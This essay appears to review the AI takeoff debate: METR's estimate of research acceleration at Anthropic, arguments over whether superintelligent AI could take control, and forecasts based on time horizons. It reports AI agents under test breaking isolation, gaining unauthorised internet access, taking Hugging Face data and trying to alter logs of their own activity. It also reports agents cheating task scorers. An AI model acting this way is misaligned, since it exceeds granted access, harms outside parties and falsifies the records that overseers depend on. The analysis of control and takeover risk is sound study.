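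Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of that August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but a reader of the public version would have got a different impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also finds it plausible that those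 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Smith objects that the assessment relies on Anthropic's own index and on private data, so deciding how much of it to believe takes a lot of guesswork. In the assessment's favour, METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

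This objection matters more for some claims than for others. If Anthropic releases the models, outsiders will be able to test them and check much of the benchmark trend. That would not let them check METR's finding that there was no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that was likely to stop further progress within twelve months. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, and METR itself was not confident, having changed its mind several times about individual bottlenecks as it received more information. The bottleneck finding matters more to the question of fast takeoff, because a company that has doubled its pace could still soon stall if it meets a bottleneck.

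### The comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses mathematics to argue that, despite the failures of research agents, it is a mistake to expect that last, human part of the work to resist automation for a long time. In a passage that Smith quotes, Patel recalls that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, in his account, AI had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. For most of that period, AI would have failed a test of whether it could do original mathematics.

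Patel argues that AI research rewards the same strengths, because much of its progress comes from great persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. He also thinks many easy discoveries remain. The field's results can be checked, and he says that wherever AI has been able to practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He adds that today's systems already work about ten times as fast as a person and continue through nights and weekends, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human.

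The analogy is a good reason not to extrapolate from the two failures Kirgis and colleagues reported. Agents that did all the engineering of a project but missed its point in July 2026 may understand it a year later, and a record of repeated failure can end abruptly. The same caution applies to Naam's flat results on OpenAI's tasks.

Patel's comparison is less convincing about how quickly feedback will arrive. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds or minutes, but a full-scale test of a new training method can take months. The results are also harder to judge than a proof, which is either right or wrong. A change to a model can make it better at programming but worse at following instructions, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an improvement. The comparison works better for the parts of AI research that resemble a proof, such as making a program run faster, than for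 the parts Lambert considers difficult.

His figure of 50 also measures the amount of work, not the rate of progress. If automated researchers did nine tenths of the work 50 times faster and the rest took as long as before, research would go 8.5 times as fast. That would still be an enormous change, but it would depend on the remaining tenth, most of which might be experiments that thinking can't speed up.

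### Which objections METR's findings weaken

METR's findings count most strongly against the claim that AI progress shows no sign of speeding up. That claim may still hold for the field as a whole, since METR's estimate was 1.4 when it included every developer, but it is now hard to defend for Anthropic. The findings also weaken the argument that AI tools only make researchers feel faster, because the acceleration appears in benchmark scores as well as in staff's own reports. Larger training runs no longer explain the acceleration well either, unless METR misread the records.

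A faster rise in AECI scores does little to weaken Lambert's point about narrowness. AECI consists of the kind of task on which he already expected AI to do well, so both he and Patel would predict such a rise. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The staff's account is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' results, because agents that can't answer a research question alone can still halve the time a good researcher needs to answer it.

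METR's comparison also can't be used to distinguish a runaway loop from Lambert's straight line. Lambert expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step" as companies applied AI to all the easy targets in their own workflow, and he compared it to earlier jumps from larger models and from models that reason at length. On his account, the pace might double and then stay there, making the line steeper but not exponential. In a runaway loop, each new model would raise the pace again. METR compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, and the second could be about twice the first in either case. A doubling is well short of proof that the loop has reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

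Another year of data would distinguish the two better than more argument about the first year. If Anthropic's pace in the second half of 2027 is still about twice the old one, despite much better models and many more agents, Lambert's frictions are probably real. If it has risen to four times the old pace and the company's chip supply has not grown faster than before, the frictions are much weaker than he thinks. METR considers the risk of still faster acceleration significant because it found no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders could check this only if Anthropic keeps reporting its pace and publishes the computing power figures missing from the present account.

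## Whether greater intelligence brings power and rapid change

If Lambert's frictions prove weak, AI companies may build systems that far surpass people at most intellectual work. To take control, such a system would have to overcome people who had AI of their own, and it would change the economy only as fast as firms and governments adopted it. Barak and his co-author Ben Edelman doubt that it would overcome those people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this too and expect the economic changes to take decades.

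### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), accept for the sake of argument that someone builds an AI system far better than any human across many fields. Whether it could take over depends, they think, on how far ahead it can usefully plan. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a piece of software or the design of a bridge. A goal is long-term if nobody can tell whether the plan was good until someone has followed it for years. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, and so is taking over the world. Their argument has five premises:

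1. People will have powerful AI systems with short-term goals, so a hostile AI would face people equipped with these tools and not people as they are today.
2. To prevail, it would need a large advantage from long-term planning itself.
3. Superior reasoning helps less the further ahead anyone plans, because complex real-world systems are chaotic.
4. Training an AI by trial and error gets much harder as its goals get longer.
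5. An AI trained on short tasks has no reason to develop long-term goals, unless they help it with those tasks.

They conclude that even a malicious long-term planner would have no insurmountable advantage over people with short-term AI.

Weather forecasting illustrates the third premise. A sophisticated model easily beats a rule of thumb for tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months away neither does much better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think business and politics are similar, citing Swedish army test scores. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors averaged 1.2 above it but earned a third as much as the executives. If long-term success depended mainly on processing information well, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations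 above the mean.

The Swedish figures compare people only with other people. As Yudkowsky told Chollet, human minds differ very little from one another, so a weak link between test scores and leadership is little evidence about the effects of a much larger difference in ability. Boards also choose executives for many other qualities, and their modest average score doesn't show that a higher one would be useless.

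Simple arithmetic supports the fourth premise. If each step of a plan has a 1 per cent chance of ruining it, 37 per cent of plans with 100 steps will succeed, but only about one in 23,000 plans with 1,000 steps will. A system learning by trial and error would therefore almost never see a long plan succeed. Nor could it go back to an earlier step and try again, as a chess program can, if the plan were something like running a company for a decade.

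Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to models that learn from whether their own attempts succeed, a kind of training that, as Barak and Edelman noted in 2022, had then achieved little outside games. AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they completed tasks that take experts seconds. But people can still check the results of these tasks, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at tasks of this kind. People can also check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem, that an Anthropic mathematician found with Claude's help in November 2026. Williams reports that others have since verified it.

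Barak and Edelman support the fifth premise with an example from language models. Once a text has repeated a word about ten times, the next repetition is easy to predict. A model trained to maximise its total score over a long text could therefore make a few bad predictions, then repeat one word for ever and score almost perfectly. Models don't do this, because training scores each prediction separately. Barak and Edelman expect that an AI programmer that also writes its own tests would likewise not sabotage one task to make later ones easier, because its training never rewarded its total score across tasks. This argument weakens as developers reward agents for completing longer projects. Barak and Edelman also admit that short-term training might produce long-term goals by accident, though they think this would be an easier problem than aligning an AI built to pursue long-term goals.

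### An AI chief executive against a human one

Barak and Edelman test their argument by imagining two competing companies, one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. If an AI adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human can check whether market share rises. An AI chief executive is worth having only if its strategies are better than any it could explain to a human. Such a strategy may be like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The company's board would have to trust the strategy blindly for years, and would benefit only by following it to the end. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to this, or that such elaborate plans would work in an unpredictable world.

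They also think the human-led company could borrow many of its rival's best ideas, because checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, for example, even though it took thousands of years to discover.

Two readers objected in the comments under the essay. One wrote that an AI needs to find only a single strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. That is too much to ask of an essay that claims only to weigh the evidence, but the reader is right that many failed attempts would be little comfort if one success were irreversible. The other reader disputed how the essay sorts professions into short-term and long-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many executives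 plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election. If the essay sorts these professions wrongly, the Swedish scores don't compare short-term work with long-term work.

A deeper problem is that an AI could gain a lasting advantage without planning far ahead. Nobody can forecast the weather three months from now, but a farmer with better three-day forecasts, updated every morning, will do better all year. An AI-run company could revise its plans every hour in the same way. Barak and Edelman can answer that a human-led company would get equally good forecasts from its own AI. The outcome would then depend less on chaos than on whether its leaders improve the company's decisions or just slow them down.

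Chess is a discouraging precedent for teams of people and AI. Such teams consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for them since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would add nothing. Business is far less predictable than chess, so human judgement may remain useful there for longer. But examining every decision would slow the company down, and an executive who avoided the delay by approving everything would hardly be in charge. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan himself has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. They would keep the right to overrule it, but such an adviser would differ little from an AI chief executive.

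### Invention, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound effects, but over decades. A new AI method has no economic effect until someone builds a product with it and people change how they work, and each stage has its own speed limits. The examples in this table come from slides Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference.

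| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, laws and institutions |

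Electricity went through the same stages. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and then they also had to hire, train and manage workers differently.

Software can reach a billion people overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to it from using it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a September 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that almost a year after OpenAI had released models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

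They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had partly been detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that adoption is slow in high-stakes work. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the usual statistics include mundane uses. In one survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

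### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that minds sit on a single scale of intelligence, on which AI will pass humans as humans passed chimpanzees. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but, unlike them, can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools, which now include AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

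Narayanan and Kapoor would stop AI from acquiring power by limiting which systems it can reach, monitoring what it does and making its actions reversible. They think this is possible without solving alignment, and say it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They oppose the view that AI gains power as its capability grows, and that this power leads to a loss of control unless the AI wants what people want.

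They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance in both areas is already close to the limit that chance imposes. The prediction about persuasion is narrow, and an AI that raised more money for charity than human fundraisers would not refute it, because people often give willingly.

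The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objects that evolution never selected people for forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological limit, since better polling, training and tools, including AI, all improve human forecasts. This answers Alexander but makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that can consult the best AI forecaster never has to do worse than that AI. The fair comparison is between AI and a team that has only the simple tools mentioned in the prediction's original wording.

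Narayanan and Kapoor say little about recursive self-improvement because they think an AI cannot remove outside obstacles by redesigning itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes them to mean that each advance must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. METR's findings at Anthropic count against that version of the claim, since the company's models have improved faster while most of the economy has barely adapted to earlier ones. The rest of the thesis allows for rapid progress in methods. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

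### What each position predicts

Barak and Edelman's argument is compatible with very rapid economic change. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, marketing and parts of science, and their argument doesn't require firms to adopt it slowly. If AI replaced most of the world's engineers within three years, that would be consistent with their argument, though it would show that Narayanan and Kapoor were badly wrong.

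If a company run entirely by AI beat human-led competitors that used equally good AI for a decade, Barak and Edelman would be wrong about long-term strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to give up their claim about people assisted by AI, but their account of adoption would still hold if most other companies took decades to follow.

Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a large advantage in forecasting events in the near future, but expect that advantage to disappear for more distant events. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have almost no advantage over a well-trained human team, even in forecasting an election a month away.

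### Adoption and output in 2026

By 2026, AI had become far more capable without an obvious change in the economy. Smith says in a Noahpinion essay that machines smarter than people have already arrived, yet employment has not been significantly disrupted and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. The journalist Derek Thompson, who worries a good deal about AI's dangers, reached a similar view of the economy that spring, pointing to average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising pay and employment even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

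Surveys suggest that AI is widely used, but not intensively. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites PwC's latest global survey of workers, in which 14 per cent used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports that only 37 per cent of the 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed in 97 countries in 2026 said AI contributed to their organisation's operating profit.

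Past forecasts also favour Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a scenario for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

Modest growth figures are still weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because people who expect one generally think the largest effects will come after AI has automated its own research. The figures count more against Christiano's version of slow takeoff, in which AI well short of AGI transforms the economy first. If AGI is near, that transformation should already be visible. The surveys are also too recent to show whether the process will take ten years or forty.

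Organisations can adopt AI very quickly in the right conditions. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic is unusually well placed to make this change because its staff build the tools, their work is already digital and no regulator has to approve it. But other AI companies have the same advantages, and a takeoff would begin at companies like these.

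Narayanan and Kapoor argue that one of the main obstacles for AI is that organisations rely on unwritten knowledge, which it has to learn separately in each place. Smith doubts that this obstacle will last. His example is Zeiss, a German firm that makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Making them takes countless small tricks spread among the firm's employees, and nobody could write them all down. Smith thinks that AI connected to cameras and sensors throughout a factory could find many such tricks by watching and experimenting. This would depend more on the ability to process a lot of data than on great intelligence. He also points out that companies can run more copies of an AI whenever they build more data centres. Even if Barak and Edelman are right that cleverer planning brings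 diminishing returns, large numbers of ordinary planners could still transform production.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and data. A few days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to Hendrix's *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (2026).

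According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, gained unauthorised internet access, took private information from Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their own activity.

The agents broke out of their restrictions to complete limited tasks, without any plan to take over the world. Barak and Edelman's argument that short-term training doesn't create distant ambitions may therefore be sound and still leave out part of the danger. They also want people to use this kind of system against long-term AI, but it would be poor protection if it evaded supervision itself.

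The response to the intrusion fits Barak and Edelman's argument better. Hugging Face detected and reconstructed it largely with AI of its own, so people equipped with AI did catch a large group of agents. However, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that safeguards on the leading models the company first tried blocked its analysis of the attack, and it had to turn to GLM, an open-weight model. The attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards, so the defenders did not at first have tools as good as the attacker's, as Barak and Edelman assume they will.

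In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor had already narrowed their claim about slow change. They said it applies to jobs and output but not to deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. The Hugging Face intrusion raises a further difficulty, because no human attacker chose the target. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said AI's risks arise in deployment rather than development, but the AI agents involved in the intrusion harmed an outside company during a developer's internal test.

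Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, thinks talk of scheming agents is misplaced. In Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), he points out that OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent, removed its safeguards against hacking and asked it to find weaknesses. On this view, the controls around the agents were at fault, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on controls. But the incident also undermines their claim that control is not especially hard, because OpenAI failed to contain the agents even though it knew it was testing hacking ability and had every reason to contain them.

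One intrusion that ended in detection falls far short of lasting power over people. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable agents could spread beyond their operators' systems and form networks that are hard to remove. They accept that defences against hacking might keep pace, since AI can speed up both attack and defence. They are less hopeful about biology, where AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Attackers would therefore have an advantage even if defenders had equally good AI, and the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would hold back only the defenders.

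## Predicting dates from trends

The time available to prepare such defences depends on when far more capable AI arrives. Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years usually extend a trend, most often in METR's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A review on the blog emptysqua.re gives the example of making a Python program run faster on a graphics chip, which takes a human specialist about eight hours.

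### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives an AI agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Skilled people have attempted many of the same tasks, and their times tell METR how long each one is. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results. If t is the length of a task, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The chance is 50 per cent when t equals h, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The exponent k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

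In May 2026, METR put the leading model's horizon at 16 hours or more at 50 per cent success, and at 3.1 hours at 80 per cent. A curve through those two points has a k of about 0.84. On that curve, the model has a 12 per cent chance of completing a task that would take a person a working month, and it reaches 99 per cent success only on tasks of about four minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

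### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so a 16-hour horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach it, and a 3.1-hour horizon has to double 5.8 times. The date then depends on the doubling time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, whereas its original data gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are close to four months. Counting from May 2026:

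| Doubling time | A month's work at 50% success | A month's work at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (March 2027) | 17 months (October 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (July 2027) | 23 months (April 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (May 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

So far the table's faster rows have fitted better. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found a doubling time of about 3.5 months among recent models and sketched a possible return to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's update of 20 November 2026 gives no sign of that return. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the best models can now do tasks that take people about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month in just over two doublings, reaching it in June 2027.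 However, METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the agreement with the middle row may be partly luck.

Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. To turn any of these dates into a date for AGI, a forecaster still has to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as AGI. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, disagreed about whether task length is a good test. One thought that an AI able to match people on tasks lasting months or years could do most of what people do. Another asked why anyone should define intelligence by how long a system can work before it becomes incoherent.

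They also disagreed about whether extending trends is a good way to forecast. One called its record shaky. The reply was that although every trend stops eventually, forecasts of a trend continuing have done better than forecasts of it stopping, because it is so hard to predict when it will stop. That is a fair reason to start from the trend, but it gives less support for extending it by six more doublings than by two.

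### Objections to the measurement

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable. METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way. If so, demanding more reliability delays the date without changing the trend. On the curve above, a month's work at 99 per cent success is about 11 doublings away, or nearly four years at four months each. This delay matters less for a research team that can run an agent five times and keep the one program that passes its tests than for a hospital, which can't repeat a patient's treatment and keep the best result.

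A second problem is that METR has timed people on very few of the long tasks. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with measured human times for only five and estimates for the rest. If every estimate were twice the true time, the true horizon would be half as long and every date in the table would move later by one doubling time, or a few months. An error that grows with task length would do more damage, because it would change the slope of the trend. METR accepts that its error margins are wide and that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. The November update added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

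Cheating can distort the score of a single model even more. Agents sometimes pass a task's scoring program without doing the task. For one model, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted such attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The difference is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Counting every cheat as a failure is the sensible rule for predicting automated research, since a company can't leave a system that fakes its results to work alone for a month. But the rule may understate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

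Toby Ord also worries that an agent may cost more for each hour of human work it replaces as tasks get longer. Suppose this cost is a tenth of a person's wage on 16-hour tasks and doubles whenever the horizon doubles. By the time the agent could do a month's work, it would cost about as much as the person. The usual reply is that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly after the first model reaches it. AI companies are also willing to pay a lot. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the median OpenAI researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, and the heaviest users spent $23,000 or more. High running costs would therefore hold back ordinary businesses much more than the companies where a takeoff would begin.

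### Tidy tasks and real research

METR concedes that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, with clear goals and scorable results. In its studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Progress on METR's tasks might therefore be a poor guide to progress in research.

AI companies have begun to publish results for agents on their own staff's work, which can be compared directly with extrapolations of METR's horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

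Much of that gap may come from how people time the tasks. METR's times come from skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a threefold or fourfold gap. With a doubling every four months, agents would make up that difference in about eight months, if the ratio stayed constant.

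Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Yet OpenAI reported that, between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, which is higher than the March figure for tasks half as long. These results are hard to reconcile with Naam's own reading in September that performance on such tasks was roughly flat.

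The two findings are compatible if agents have improved faster at long tasks they usually fail than at doing short tasks reliably. In that case the 50 and 80 per cent trends are diverging, though METR assumes in its answer to Marcus that they won't. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work. Success also varies a lot by type of work. TechRadar reports a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users.

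METR's November update tested models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. The results support Lambert's view that choosing what to do and judging the outcome will be the last parts of research AI learns to do. However, they come from one round of tests, and METR does not have a long enough record on such tasks to show a trend.

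### *AI 2027* and its record

A scenario model combines a trend with assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development. The best-known example is the model behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *AI 2027* first estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. It did this partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, and partly by predicting when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks and adding time for the gap between the benchmark and the job itself. It then estimated how long people alone would need for each later step towards superintelligence, and divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people ten years and AI made research 20 times as fast, the step would take six months.

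The first stage drew criticism because one version of its curve assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, as with the shrinking generations in Good's argument. The assumption makes little difference at first. Starting from a time horizon of 16 hours, the accelerating curve reaches tasks that take one person a month after 12 months, while a steady trend reaches them after 14. For tasks that take a year, the figures are 21 and 28 months, and for tasks that take a century, about 30 and 54. More dramatic predictions therefore depend more on the assumed acceleration and less on the data.

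There is reason to expect some acceleration. A competent person can work on a project of almost any length, so an AI that matched people at everything would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. The shorter doubling times since 2024 are also consistent with acceleration. But there have been too few doublings to tell whether each one takes 10 per cent less time than the last or whether the pace changed once and then settled.

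FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Lambert responded to the scenario in April 2025 with an early version of his argument about friction. He doubted that skill at well-defined coding tasks would quickly turn into skill at AI research as a whole.

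For the first year, the sceptics looked right. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. In February 2026, the project estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. A comment on that assessment argued that the scenario's forecast of AI's help to researchers deserved a higher score. According to the comment, the forecast started from too high a figure because METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, had not yet come out, but growth since then had been substantial.

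In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder then moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. In November, Naam compared the original scenario with the companies' records and found that it overstated the length of real tasks that AI can do by more than a hundred times. The scenario had AI completing tasks of several months by then. Its forecast of how much AI would speed up research has been much more accurate, if METR's findings at Anthropic are right.

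Ajeya Cotra's older model, which estimated that AGI would arrive around the 2050s, shows how much a single input can matter. Its figure for progress in algorithms proved far too low. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one side blamed that figure, which came from the only study available. The other side suspected that modellers adjust their inputs until the answer seems reasonable, and noted that Cotra later shortened her timeline through about five separate changes. Outsiders can't confirm or rule out that suspicion, but it applies equally to models that produce the early dates now in fashion.

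### What surveys of experts predict

Surveys give later dates than trends do, and use more demanding definitions. AI Impacts asks machine learning researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer is 2042. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, but the median answer for when machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

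The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting events, gave 2047. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. This implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median would be later.

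A system could therefore automate AI research in 2028 and still not count as AGI under this definition for years, if it were worse than the best tenth of professionals at a few occupations. So someone can consistently predict that AI research will be automated in 2028 and that AGI will arrive years later.

The institute also said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to move the survey dates earlier, but it isn't enough to work out how much earlier. The experts underestimated progress on benchmarks, while their dates for AGI also depend on how fast AI changes the economy, which has consistently been slower than its progress on benchmarks.

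### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to shorten their timelines within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median for this had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

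The 1.7-fold speed-up attributed to AI in METR's figures surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. They calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

They reached the new dates by several routes:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste, meaning the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
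- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic says its AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the old model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The second and third use figures from Anthropic or its staff, and the fourth uses METR's estimate for Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or if METR has overestimated AI's contribution to it, several of the dates would change together. Lifland and colleagues say the modelling was rushed and may contain mistakes, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

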